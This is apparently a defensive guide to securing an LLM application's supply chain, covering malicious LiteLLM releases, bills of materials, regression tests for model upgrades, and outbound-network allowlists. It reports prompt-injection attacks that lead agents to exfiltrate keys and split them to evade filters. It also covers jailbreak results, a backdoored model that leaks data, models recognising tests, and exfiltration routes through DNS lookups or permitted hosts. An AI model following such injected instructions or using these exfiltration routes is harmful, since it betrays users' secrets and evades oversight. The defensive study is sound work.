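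The models tended to choose popular releases from 9 to 31 months before their knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. All ten favoured the same small set of risky versions. In one example from the paper, a model chose version 41.0.3 of `cryptography`, a widely used Python package. That version installs without an error but has seven known vulnerabilities. A reviewer can mistake an exact version like this for careful pinning, and it is old enough to pass any cooldown.

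The old versions often didn't work with the code either. When the researchers ran tests on the code with the chosen versions, between 6% and 49% passed, depending on the model. Many failed because the packages wouldn't install.

The researchers deliberately gave rare libraries about the same chance of selection as common ones, so these percentages don't describe a typical project. The models also chose versions from memory, while a coding agent with internet access can look up current releases.

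Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them version constraints from an outside source greatly reduced the number of vulnerable choices. The billing company should therefore have its package installer choose the versions and check them against an advisory database, whichever assistant writes the code. Wang and colleagues also cite an industry analysis of 36,870 AI-assisted upgrade recommendations, in which about 28% of the suggested versions were hallucinated.

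### Bills of materials

After an attack, a company needs to find out quickly whether it has the malicious release anywhere. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components in a standard format that programs can search. It normally gives each component's name, version, supplier and dependencies, and can also include hashes and licences. A lock file has some of this information for one package manager, while an SBOM can cover a whole container image, including Python and the operating system's libraries.

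If the billing company had forty applications and kept an SBOM for each, one search in March would have found every copy of LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8, including those installed as transitive dependencies. It should keep old SBOMs, with the dates each image ran. A server might have run the malicious October image for an hour and then restarted with a clean one, so a list of what is running now would not show the malicious image. Recording image digests also helps, because PyTorchKR published the digest of the malicious image.

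An SBOM for the assistant would not have listed the laptop plugin that brought LiteLLM to FutureSearch's researcher, so companies need inventories of programmers' machines too. SBOMs also can't prevent a bad choice of version because, as Wang and colleagues point out, these tools usually examine a version only after someone has written it into the project's files.

An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. Two common SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for these, including a model's training and intended use. The support assistant's list could give the embedding model's repository, commit, file hashes and tokenizer. For the hosted model, it could give only the provider and snapshot name. If researchers found a backdoor in the embedding model, the company could search for the file by its hash, even if someone had renamed it.

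### What guidance and law ask for

Three documents from OWASP, NIST and the European Union ask for much of this, but only the EU's is binding.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, puts supply-chain risk third in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for LLM applications. It advises companies to vet suppliers, keep an up-to-date inventory of components, and check models with signatures and file hashes.

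The US standards agency NIST published SP 800-218A, a voluntary secure development profile for generative AI, in July 2024. The profile adds AI-specific tasks to NIST's general advice on secure software. These tasks include verifying where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it, and scanning it for malicious content before use.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under its timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since September 11, 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 11, 2027, they must also check the third-party components they use, fix vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period and keep an SBOM.

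The Act requires the SBOM to cover at least the product's top-level dependencies. A company that listed only those could have missed LiteLLM in March if it had been installed as a dependency of an agent framework. The billing company's assistant might fall outside the Act if customers use it only as an online service. But a desktop or phone app that the company sold in the EU would normally be covered, along with any online service the app needed to work.

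## Regression tests before an upgrade

Reviewing a release shows what changed in its files, but not always how the support assistant will behave afterwards, and the billing company can't review a hosted model at all. It therefore has to test each new version before customers use it. A regression test is a test repeated after a change to find anything the change broke.

In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023), Ma, Yang and Kästner made an early case for extending the long-standing practice of regression testing to hosted models. They argued that testers should score groups of related cases instead of single answers, record both the prompt and the model they used, and allow for random variation.

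### Required behaviours, grouped by risk

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a procedure for regression testing. The company writes down how the model must behave and sets a measurable threshold for each requirement. It groups its test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause and scores each group separately. Before an upgrade, a gate compares the scores with the thresholds and blocks the release if any group falls short. In the paper's example, an assistant that writes code must pass more than 95% of its tests on complex database work, format 100% of its structured output correctly and commit no security violations.

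The billing company's suite might look like this:

| Group | Example test | What the company checks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | A customer asks for a bill to go to an address outside the business | Whether the model requests the email | No failures in 300 runs |
| Hidden instructions | An uploaded invoice contains text telling the assistant to forward every bill to a stranger | Every recipient of every message sent | No significant rise in failures over the current version |
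| Separation of customers | The bakery asks about the law firm's contract | Whether any of the law firm's text reaches the prompt | No failures |
| Tool permissions | The mail plugin tries to read the provider keys | Whether the system denies access | No failures |
| Output format | The bakery asks for a copy of its June bill | Whether the assistant's code can read the model's request | At least 99% correct |
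| Ordinary service | The bakery asks why its June bill was higher | Whether the answer gives the right reason | At least 95% correct |

The company needs the last group because a model that refused every request would pass most of the other tests.

The tests of customer separation and tool permissions mostly check code, so one run of each is usually enough, and good test data matters more than repeated runs. The company could create two fake customers and give each one documents containing a unique phrase. One document should have no customer label, since an upgrade can change how the store treats missing labels. The test should check the passages the store returns as well as the assistant's answer, because the model might receive another customer's document without mentioning it.

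Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document it was only supposed to read, is harder to test for. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 40 tasks for AI agents and 56 accompanying attacks. They ran the tasks with and without attacks to separate an attack's effect from the model's ordinary mistakes. After each run, a program checked what the agent had done, such as whether it had changed a protected file. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of the attacked runs, so searching the answers for refusals would have revealed almost nothing. The billing company could connect the assistant to a fake mail server, upload an invoice with hidden instructions and check what the assistant sends and to whom.

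*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends testing the guardrails, the software around the model and the whole application separately. The assistant's code compares each email address with the customer's records. If a new model stopped refusing to email outsiders, this check would still block the emails, and a test of the whole assistant would still pass. The company would have lost one of its two protections without knowing. The company should therefore record both the emails the model requests and the emails that leave the mail server.

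Because the model's wording varies, the company can't check answers against a stored text. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests checking properties that should hold in every run. One is that the assistant never requests an email to an address outside the customer's records. Other properties involve comparing runs. For example, if a tester makes the same forbidden request politely, angrily and in Spanish, the model should refuse all three times.

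The suite should also record how long each answer takes and what it costs. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared code written by pairs of models for speed as well as correctness, and found that moving from GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini worsened the code's execution time by up to 80%. The LiteLLM fault of July 2026 raised some teams' spending but left the answers correct, so only a record of costs would have revealed it.

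### What the gate approves

The gate should approve one exact combination of lock file, container image, model snapshot, prompt and tool descriptions, because a change to any of them can change the results. Ma, Yang and Kästner tested models on detecting abusive comments. Moving from the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 to the June one lowered accuracy from 77% to 67% with a simple instruction, but raised it from 73% to 77% when the prompt also contained two examples. If the new model fails a test, rewriting the prompt may therefore fix the failure, but the company then has to repeat the whole suite because the new prompt may break something else.

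If the gate blocks a new library version, the company can stay on the old one, provided it can accept that version's known flaws. It can't keep using a hosted model after the retirement date. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, so the company should run its test suite on the replacement in the first week of that period, to leave time for rewriting prompts or choosing another model.

There is little evidence so far on how well such gates work. Chishti and colleagues tried theirs with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times by hand through the public website. Test results for database and login code stayed stable between versions, but structured output often changed. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one program in JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in unrequested extra data. An overall score could have hidden this difference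 between the kinds of test.

The trial was too small to show how often upgrades cause such problems. In one case, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that the provider had silently changed something. But if the model made this mistake 20% of the time, it would still pass five runs in a row about a third of the time, so chance could also explain the result. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that nobody yet has a good way to tell whether a set of prompts covers enough of the important behaviour.

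### How an average hides a lost protection

A new model usually gets some cases right that the old one got wrong, and some wrong that the old one got right. A negative flip is a case that the old version passed and the new version fails. Suppose the company runs 100 cases once on each version, with these results:

| Group | Cases | Old version passed | New version passed | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
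| Refusals | 20 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Everything else | 80 | 70 | 78 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 93 | 5 | 8 |

The overall score rises from 90 to 93, so a company that looked only at that score would release the new version. The new version explains bills better, but it is also more likely to email them to strangers.

A paired comparison uses only the 13 cases whose result changed. If the two versions were equally good, each would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. A split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur by chance 58% of the time, so the overall improvement may not be real. In the refusal group, all five changes were losses, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

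Statisticians call this McNemar's test. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) uses it to compare two ways of running AI agents that fix code, and notes that the test treats each result as fixed. But if a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time, it will pass on the first run and fail on the second 9% of the time even if nothing has changed. The company should therefore rerun the five lost cases many times on both versions.

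Several studies have measured how common negative flips are, meaning answers that go from right to wrong after an upgrade. Ma, Yang and Kästner compared five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 and treated each pair as a possible upgrade. On average, 10.9% of answers were negative flips. In 87.9% of the upgrades that improved accuracy, the newer model got at least one answer wrong that the older model had got right. The second figure is less striking given that each comparison covered 174 or 1,000 texts and one such answer was enough to count.

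Which answers got worse matters more for security. In a set of GitHub discussions, 42.5% were abusive, but 90% of the negative flips were on abusive ones. A website that used the model as a filter would have let more abuse through after an upgrade, even if accuracy on harmless discussions had improved. Of the flips, 63.8% were on discussions where the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated runs. Running a model on different chips mainly changes borderline answers, but a new model can reverse confident ones, so the company also has to retest requests that the old model always refused.

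Recent models show the same pattern as these early ones. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five upgrades between small open models. Each upgrade raised average accuracy, but on one set of programming tasks, where the old models had solved between 121 and 296, the new ones failed 17 to 40 of those.

Sheng and Lu also looked for a way to predict which cases would flip. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often with code and harder mathematics. No measure worked everywhere, and most of them need access to the model's internals, which a customer of a hosted service doesn't have. The company therefore can't save money by testing only the cases it expects to flip.

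*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares successive models' ratings of how well a passage answers a search query with ratings by people. Between Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and version 3.5, the share of exact matches rose from 47% to 54% on one set of queries and from 59% to 62% on another, but 5.7% of the ratings went from right to wrong. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, a smaller update, 2.3% did.

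The change from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini was much worse, at 28%. This is probably a share of all ratings, which would mean the newer model got wrong nearly half of the ratings that the older one had got right. Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the older model's correct ratings, but accuracy fell by more than that would allow. With a more structured prompt, the same upgrade increased accuracy, so the newer model was not simply worse at the task. A different prompt might have avoided much of the loss.

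### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Some of the assistant's good behaviour may come from the old model's defaults rather than the company's instructions. Suppose the old model always shortened bank account numbers to the last four digits. The company never had to ask for this, so its prompt and tests don't cover it, and a new model might print the numbers in full.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models met requirements that were stated in the prompt and ones that were not. It used 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated only half of the requirements for its task. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time.

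They then compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Meta's Llama 3. Performance fell in 22.9% of cases. When a requirement was missing from the prompt, performance on it fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as when the prompt included it. Even between the May and August 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o, the model became 14% less likely to mention customer support information when the prompt did not ask for it.

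It is better to state only the security-critical requirements in the prompt and test the others without stating them. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy could fall by 19% as the number of requirements in the prompt grew, because the models struggled to follow them all. To find the unstated requirements, the company can read a sample of good answers from the current version and look for shared features that customers rely on.

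### How many runs are enough

A few successful runs say little about a rare failure. If the model fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%. For 300 runs without a failure it is:

*1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or 1%*

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
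|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A rule that allows no failures will also block some good versions. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300. Programmers may then rerun the suite until it passes, which makes a bad version more likely to get through. A model with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. The company should decide in advance how many runs to do, and count the failures from all of them.

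The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real requests. If the company sends one prompt 300 times at temperature zero, the answers may be nearly identical, which makes the runs closer to one observation than to 300. Repeating the prompt at the assistant's normal temperature tests how reliably the model handles that prompt, but not others. To learn about refusals in general, the company needs many differently worded requests.

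Attackers can also try repeatedly. If 1% of attempts succeed and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 63%. A failure rate that is acceptable for formatting may therefore be far too high for a safeguard.

Comparing two versions takes more runs than testing one. Suppose hidden instructions succeed against the current version 2% of the time, and the company wants to notice if this rises to 5%. It uses a 5% threshold for false alarms, asks only whether the new version is worse, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. These choices give the values 1.645 and 0.842 from the normal distribution, and the number of runs per version is approximately:

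*(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 460*

Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 10% takes about 110 runs per version, while detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,000. Running the same cases on both versions and comparing the results case by case can reduce the number of runs needed if the two versions tend to fail on the same cases.

Testing several groups increases the number of false alarms. With six groups and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. The company could use a stricter threshold for each group, but it would miss more real problems. For the security groups, it may prefer to accept the false alarms and investigate them.

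*AgentAssay* (2026) counts a drop in the pass rate as a regression only if it exceeds a margin chosen in advance, and adds a third verdict, besides pass and fail, for inconclusive results. It also describes ways to cut the cost of testing by a factor of 5 to 20, such as adjusting the number of runs to how much the agent's behaviour varies. The support assistant's runs are short, and at two cents each, 460 runs on each of two versions would cost about $18. For an agent that works for an hour on every task, the company might run the tests only if it can make such savings.

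### Errors by automated graders

Each test run has to be graded as a pass or a fail. A short program can reliably check an email's recipient, but judging whether an answer reveals too much about another customer requires understanding language. Companies often use a second LLM for the second kind of check, because people can't read thousands of answers before every upgrade.

Automated graders disagree, sometimes widely. Nguyen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 15.4% using programs that checked for specific effects, and 19.6% using an AI grader. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, asked five models to judge 6,840 responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the responses harmful, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20.0%. Franco counted a response as harmful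 only if at least four of the five models rated it harmful.

Simple rules for scoring answers can undercount or overcount harmful ones. When Franco read a sample of the confirmed cases, about a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational explanation and then supplied the harmful content anyway. A program that searched for "I can't help with that" would have counted some of these as refusals. An answer that doesn't refuse may also be harmless. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that treating every non-refusal as a success for the attacker overstated harmful results two- to threefold when the researchers tested attacks on the model they had developed them for.

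Even a good grader can make small changes in the failure rate hard to detect. The graders that Yang and colleagues used agreed with people 95.6% of the time. Suppose the billing company's grader misjudges 4.4% of good answers and 4.4% of bad ones. If the true failure rate rises from 2% to 5%, the measured rate will rise from 6.2% to 9.0%. Across the two versions, most of the measured failures will be the grader's mistakes, and the company will need about 1,150 runs per version instead of 460.

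The grader may also change. Yu and colleagues found negative flips in models that act as graders, which shows what can happen when a company upgrades its grader. The assistant might appear less safe when only the grader has changed. The company should save the answers from both versions of the assistant and grade them with the same model snapshot. When that snapshot is no longer available, the company can regrade the saved answers with the new one. A person should read every apparent failure in the security groups, and a sample of the passes, without knowing which version produced them.

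### Upgrades that weakened a safeguard

Providers test their models before release, and their own results show that safety can fall in some areas while it improves in others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of responses that did not break its rules, on conversations chosen because earlier models had found them difficult:

| Category | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
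|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 83.2% | 92.1% |
| Self-harm | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Sexual content | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 96.5% | 92.6% |
| Graphic violence | 85.2% | 78.1% |

OpenAI describes the drops for self-harm and sexual content as regressions but says those for the two violence categories have low statistical significance. The drop for graphic violence is the largest in the table, so OpenAI may have had too few cases to be sure about it. OpenAI released the model, relying partly on additional safeguards in ChatGPT to block sexual content. A company that uses a model through the API can't assume the same safeguards apply.

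An upgrade can also weaken resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model is better than Opus 4.7 at refusing malicious requests, but somewhat less robust in several settings where it acts as an agent, including against prompt injection. Anthropic adds that its safeguards close the gap in practice. VentureBeat, citing the card, reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The older Sonnet 4.6 did worse without safeguards, at 50.7%, so Opus 4.8 was not weaker than every older model. The safeguards' large effect is a good reason for the billing company to test the assistant with the same safeguards and settings that customers will have.

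Outside researchers have found larger regressions. Franco tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and two attack methods. Attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The success rate of one method, which rewrites a request once to make it more persuasive, rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. But with the other method, attacks involving child safety became less successful.

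These figures are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size. Franco used a different AI model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1 than for those on Fable 5, and a better attacker would make any target look weaker. Fable 5 also gave no response to 44% of the attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1, and an empty response can't be harmful. That explains much of the difference for the more elaborate method, but not for persuasion, where a large gap remained among the requests that each model answered. The tests also left out the filters and monitoring that a real product might have.

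The Gemma study compared four generations of Google's open models, and Gemma 3 was the easiest to attack in all three repetitions, although it was not the oldest. In the same study, only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that produced harmful content from one generation also did so from another. Regression tests usually repeat a saved list of attacks, but a new model might resist nearly all the attacks that worked on the old one and still be vulnerable to different ones. The company should keep its saved attacks and also search for new ones on each new model, with the same amount of effort each time so that the results stay comparable.

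### Harm that passes every test

A regression test finds changes only in the behaviour it measures, so a library that steals credentials but otherwise works normally can pass every test of answers, refusals and formatting.

Running the tests could even cause the theft, because malware like that in LiteLLM 1.107.0 would run before the first test question. The company should run its tests on an isolated machine with fake customers, low-value keys made only for testing and no access to its real systems. If the tests need a hosted model, the machine should be able to reach that provider and nothing else.

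Regression tests can catch some malicious changes if they check the affected behavior. For example, a fake mail server that recorded every recipient would have exposed the malicious change in `postmark-mcp` on the first message.

Such a test detects malicious behaviour only if that behaviour occurs during the test. An attacker could wait for a set number of requests, as one malicious relay did, or for a particular date, customer or phrase. If one ordinary request in 10,000 contained the trigger, 1,000 test requests would have about a 10% chance of including it. If the trigger were a random string known only to the attacker, the company would almost certainly never send it. Trying the new version on a few customers first would help little, since they would be just as unlikely to send it.

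A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Anthropic found signs that Opus 4.8 was aware of being evaluated, though the effects on its behaviour appeared modest. Test requests modelled on real conversations are less likely to be recognized than obvious tricks with a customer called "Test User 1".

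## Restricting and monitoring outbound connections

Malware that passes every test still has to send the keys it steals to a computer that the attacker controls. The support assistant needs to contact only a few destinations, so the billing company can block almost every other connection. Logging the allowed connections also helps the company notice a theft and determine its extent.

### How default-deny networking works

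A program on a server can usually connect to any address on the internet. Under default-deny networking, the company lists the destinations a component may contact in an outbound allowlist, and the network blocks all others. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes such a design for AI agents. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely, so none of its rules rely on the model behaving well. The paper reports no measurements, but its network rules use existing tools.

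Each component needs its own network identity. If the assistant, the vector store and the mail plugin share one, the same network rules apply to all three, so each gets their combined permissions. Running them in separate containers lets the company write a separate list of allowed destinations for each.

The gateway library can't have its own list of allowed destinations because it runs inside the assistant's process. The company could run the gateway as a separate server. Then only that server could reach the model provider, and the assistant would hold only a key to the gateway. But the company would have to protect another server, and attackers look for servers of this kind.

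The rules have to operate outside the process they restrict, because malware in the assistant can change anything the assistant can, including a list of blocked sites in its own Python code. It can't change a rule in the cloud provider's network unless it also gains administrator rights there.

Outbound rules also need to cover DNS lookups. Before a program connects to a provider by name, it gets the numeric address from a DNS resolver. Older firewalls filter by numeric address, but a large provider's addresses change often, so Podala Narasimha recommends tools that filter by name. One of these, Cilium, reads the DNS responses for approved names and allows connections to the addresses in them.

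A DNS lookup can also carry stolen data. Suppose an attacker owns `attacker.example`, and the malware looks up a name made of a stolen key followed by `.attacker.example`. The company's resolver forwards the query to the attacker's name server, which records the key. A name can have up to 253 characters, so one or two lookups are enough for a typical provider key. Podala Narasimha's sample policy allows connections to only one outside host but leaves this route open because it lets the agent look up any name. The company's resolver should resolve only names on the allowlist.

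The rules also have to cover addresses inside the cloud. A cloud server can get temporary credentials from a metadata service at `169.254.169.254`, and the October LiteLLM malware requested them. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes flaws in LiteLLM's gateway server that let an attacker run code with full control of the machine and steal its cloud credentials without a malicious release. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends blocking metadata services, private addresses, internal names and administrative services unless a component clearly needs them. A component that needs cloud access can have its own credentials with narrow permissions.

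### The support assistant's allowlist

| Component | Destinations it may contact |
|---|---|
| Assistant, including the gateway library | The vector store, the embedding model, the mail plugin, the customer database and one host at the model provider |
| Vector store | None |
| Embedding model | None |
| Mail plugin | The mail service |
| Build server, while downloading packages | The company's private mirror |
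| Build server, while building and scanning | None |
| Test machine | The model provider, with a test key, and the fake mail server |

A component with no permitted destinations can still answer requests that reach it. For example, the vector store can return passages to the assistant but can't start a connection.

The allowlist leaves out GitHub, so the gateway library can't download new lists of models and prices. The company may lose cost tracking for new models until its next upgrade, but the model list can no longer change between upgrades. The embedding model's files have to be in the container image because a restarted server can't download them.

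These rules also protect against some flaws in legitimate software. The attack Tonglet described on Chroma's Python server required the server to download a malicious model from Hugging Face. A server with no outbound access could not have fetched it.

### The LiteLLM theft with an allowlist in place

If the company had rebuilt the assistant at noon UTC on October 21 with this allowlist in force and received LiteLLM 1.107.0, the malware would still have started with Python and read the provider keys and the database password. Its request to the metadata service would have failed. It would then have tried to send everything it had collected to `www.litellm.dev/healthcheck`, an address PyTorchKR gives in full, and the resolver would have returned no answer.

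Someone skimming a log might have mistaken that lookalike address for a routine LiteLLM health check. A short allowlist that required exact matches would have blocked it, along with the March destination, `models.litellm.cloud`. A rule that allowed any name containing "litellm" would have let both through.

The background program that checked GitHub every hour for a server address would also have failed. If the company had allowed connections to GitHub, the program could have read the address but not connected to the server.

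The malware would still have been running with the assistant's permissions, so it could have deleted customer records, altered the bakery's documents or used the mail plugin to send a message. The LiteLLM attackers wrote their malware to work on thousands of machines, so it sent everything to their own server. An attacker who targeted this company in particular could write malware that used only the connections the company allows.

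### How attackers can use a permitted host

An attacker can be a customer of the same model provider as the company. Malware in the company's assistant could then send documents to the provider's real address with the attacker's API key instead of the company's. The documents would arrive in the attacker's account, while the network log would show an ordinary connection to a permitted host. Any permitted service that accepts uploads from the public has this weakness, including code-hosting and file-sharing sites.

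Some cloud storage services put all their customers under one domain, so a rule that allows the domain for the company's own files also allows it for an attacker's. The account name may appear only inside the encrypted request, where a filter that checks hostnames can't read it.

Attackers can also break into a permitted site or find a page on it that redirects visitors elsewhere. A filter therefore has to check the destination again after every redirect. The malicious `postmark-mcp` plugin sent hidden copies of emails through the mail service it was supposed to use, which required neither a break-in nor a redirect.

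Account-level restrictions close part of this gap. Podala Narasimha cites Google's VPC Service Controls, which limit where data in Google's services can go even if the caller has a valid login. The company could also route model requests through a small proxy that removes any key the caller supplies and adds the company's own. Requests would then go to the company's account, where the attacker couldn't read them. The proxy would need to hold the provider key instead of the assistant, and it would have to decrypt each request to change it.

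Restricting an API key reduces the damage if it leaks. If the assistant normally spends $20 a day on two models, its key could be limited to those two models and $50 a day, so a thief could spend no more than that each day.

Limits on the volume of outbound data help prevent large thefts, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends them for companies that need to protect a model's weights. At a limit of 10 megabytes a day, copying 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 27 years. No practical limit would stop the theft of a provider key, which is only about a hundred characters long.

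### Gateways and agents that need many destinations

LiteLLM can reach more than 100 providers, but a company needs to allow connections only to those it uses. The list of allowed providers is easy to maintain for the support assistant. A shared gateway serving forty teams, however, may need a new destination every week, and if approval takes several days, people will start looking for ways to bypass it.

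Podala Narasimha also lists technical limits. Microsoft's name-based filtering for Kubernetes is a paid extra and may slow down above about 1,000 requests a second per pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs. Google's allows at most 50 IP addresses per domain name. Amazon's built-in network rules can't filter by name, so on Amazon's cloud, the company would have to add Cilium or send all its traffic through a proxy. The support assistant is unlikely to reach the request limit or the address limit, but a busy gateway could.

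An agent that browses the web can't have a short allowlist. Restricting it to reading pages doesn't prevent data theft, because the URL it requests can contain stolen data. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silent Egress* that asking the user to approve every request doesn't work either, since few users could tell a genuine "connectivity check" from a theft.

Separating browsing from private data works better. Drawing on an observation by Willison and a rule from Meta, Podala Narasimha argues that serious harm usually requires an agent to combine exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to send data out or change something. The company could give one component open access to the web but no keys or customer documents. Another component would handle the documents without web access, and the company's code would decide which questions could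 pass between them. That code would also have to remove private details, because a question can itself reveal something, such as the name of a client that the law firm is billing. The text that the browsing component returns may still contain malicious instructions.

### Results from agent sandboxes and build systems

Lan and colleagues tested how well an allowlist protects an agent from hidden instructions. They asked an agent running qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, to summarize web pages. In 480 runs, the pages contained instructions to send a secret key from the agent's prompt to an attacker's address. The agent contacted that address in 423 of those runs, and in 95% of the successful attacks the answer shown to the user looked harmless. It never contacted the address in 120 runs with ordinary pages.

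They then ran one version of the attack 30 times against each of several defences.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to contact the attacker | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| An instruction to ignore commands in web pages | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Both of these | 17 | 17 |
| Outbound allowlist | 30 | 0 |

The zero is unsurprising because the attacker's domain, `evil-collector.net`, was not on the allowlist. The agent's behavior is more informative. It tried to reach the domain in all 30 of those runs, so the protection came entirely from the network. A larger model might have followed the malicious instructions less often. The researchers also made the attack easy by placing the key directly in the prompt, and they did not test leaks through DNS lookups.

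A filter for suspicious addresses also blocked every attempt, but one of its rules rejected paths containing "collect", a word the attack used in its path. The October malware's address would have passed because neither its ending nor its path was on the filter's list.

Filters that look for secrets in the traffic can also miss a secret that has been split up. When the malicious page told the agent to split the key into pieces of four characters, the share of runs with sensitive data in the first request fell from 97% to 26%. One of the filters tested looked only for random-looking values longer than ten characters, so it would have ignored such pieces. An allowlist blocks requests to unlisted destinations whether they contain the whole key or a piece of it.

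*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a model with a hidden backdoor that leaks data in ordinary-looking web requests. Filters on the documents the agent retrieved did not stop the leaks. The paper recommends an allowlist together with limits on how much data each tool can send and how random that data can look.

There is still little research on restricting and monitoring outbound connections. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only one paper under outbound network control. In that paper, filtering messages between agents substantially reduced the success rate across hundreds of simulated attacks.

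For build systems, there is more advice than measurement. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that participants at an industry meeting discussed cutting off a build's network access once it has downloaded its dependencies. To guard against malware like LiteLLM's, the build server should download the packages without installing them, disconnect, and only then install them and start Python. If LiteLLM had isolated its pipeline's scanning step this way, the altered Trivy could still have read the PyPI token in March but could not have sent it out. The pipeline would have had to download the scanner's list of known flaws beforehand.

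*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) tests a related restriction, which limits what each step of a GitHub build can do with the repository's token instead of giving every step in a job the same rights. In tests on 46 repositories, the restriction changed the behaviour of only one job, which was blocked on purpose, and slowed each step by 7.9% on average. The paper did not test network filtering, but its results suggest that build systems can tolerate much tighter rules than they usually have.

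### What to log and what to compare it with

The company should log every outbound connection and name lookup, whether allowed or refused. Each record should include the time, the component, the destination and the amount of data sent. The content of the traffic is less useful, because the October malware encrypted what it stole. The logs should go to a separate system that the assistant can't alter.

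For model calls, the company should record which key was used, the model, the number of tokens and the cost. For tool calls, it should record the tool and its inputs, such as an email's recipient. It has to keep keys and passwords out of these logs, which LiteLLM failed to do in March.

A baseline describes what each component normally does. The vector store never starts a connection, so a single attempt should raise an alarm. The assistant contacts the same five destinations every day, so a refused lookup for a sixth means that either a programmer forgot to update the list of allowed destinations or something is wrong. Podala Narasimha also suggests watching for a sudden rise in refused tool calls, which often indicates an attempted prompt injection.

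A baseline drawn only from past behaviour can include an attacker's activity. The October attacker was inside LiteLLM's systems for eleven days before publishing anything. The company should therefore compare each baseline with what the component is supposed to do.

An agent's actions vary more than its destinations, which makes unusual actions harder to identify. The survey of coding-agent research describes Agent-Sentry, a monitor that learns normal sequences of actions from past runs. In two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of the prompt injections that would otherwise have succeeded and let through 95.1% of normal runs. At the same error rate, it would interrupt about 49 of every 1,000 normal conversations the support assistant had in a day. The company might therefore use it only in conversations where the assistant is about to send an email.

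### Decoy credentials and unusual spending

A decoy credential is a key that looks real but that no legitimate program uses. The company could put a login for an empty cloud account among the assistant's settings and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. Malware that copies every setting will copy the decoy too. If each machine has a different decoy, the alarm also shows which machine had its keys stolen.

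Decoy credentials work because thieves test what they steal, as they did with the bait credentials that Liu and colleagues exposed to relays. Servers can also be decoys. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz's decoy servers recorded attackers stealing credentials, running commands and mining cryptocurrency. A decoy credential gives no warning if the thief never tries it, and by the time it does, the thief already has the real keys.

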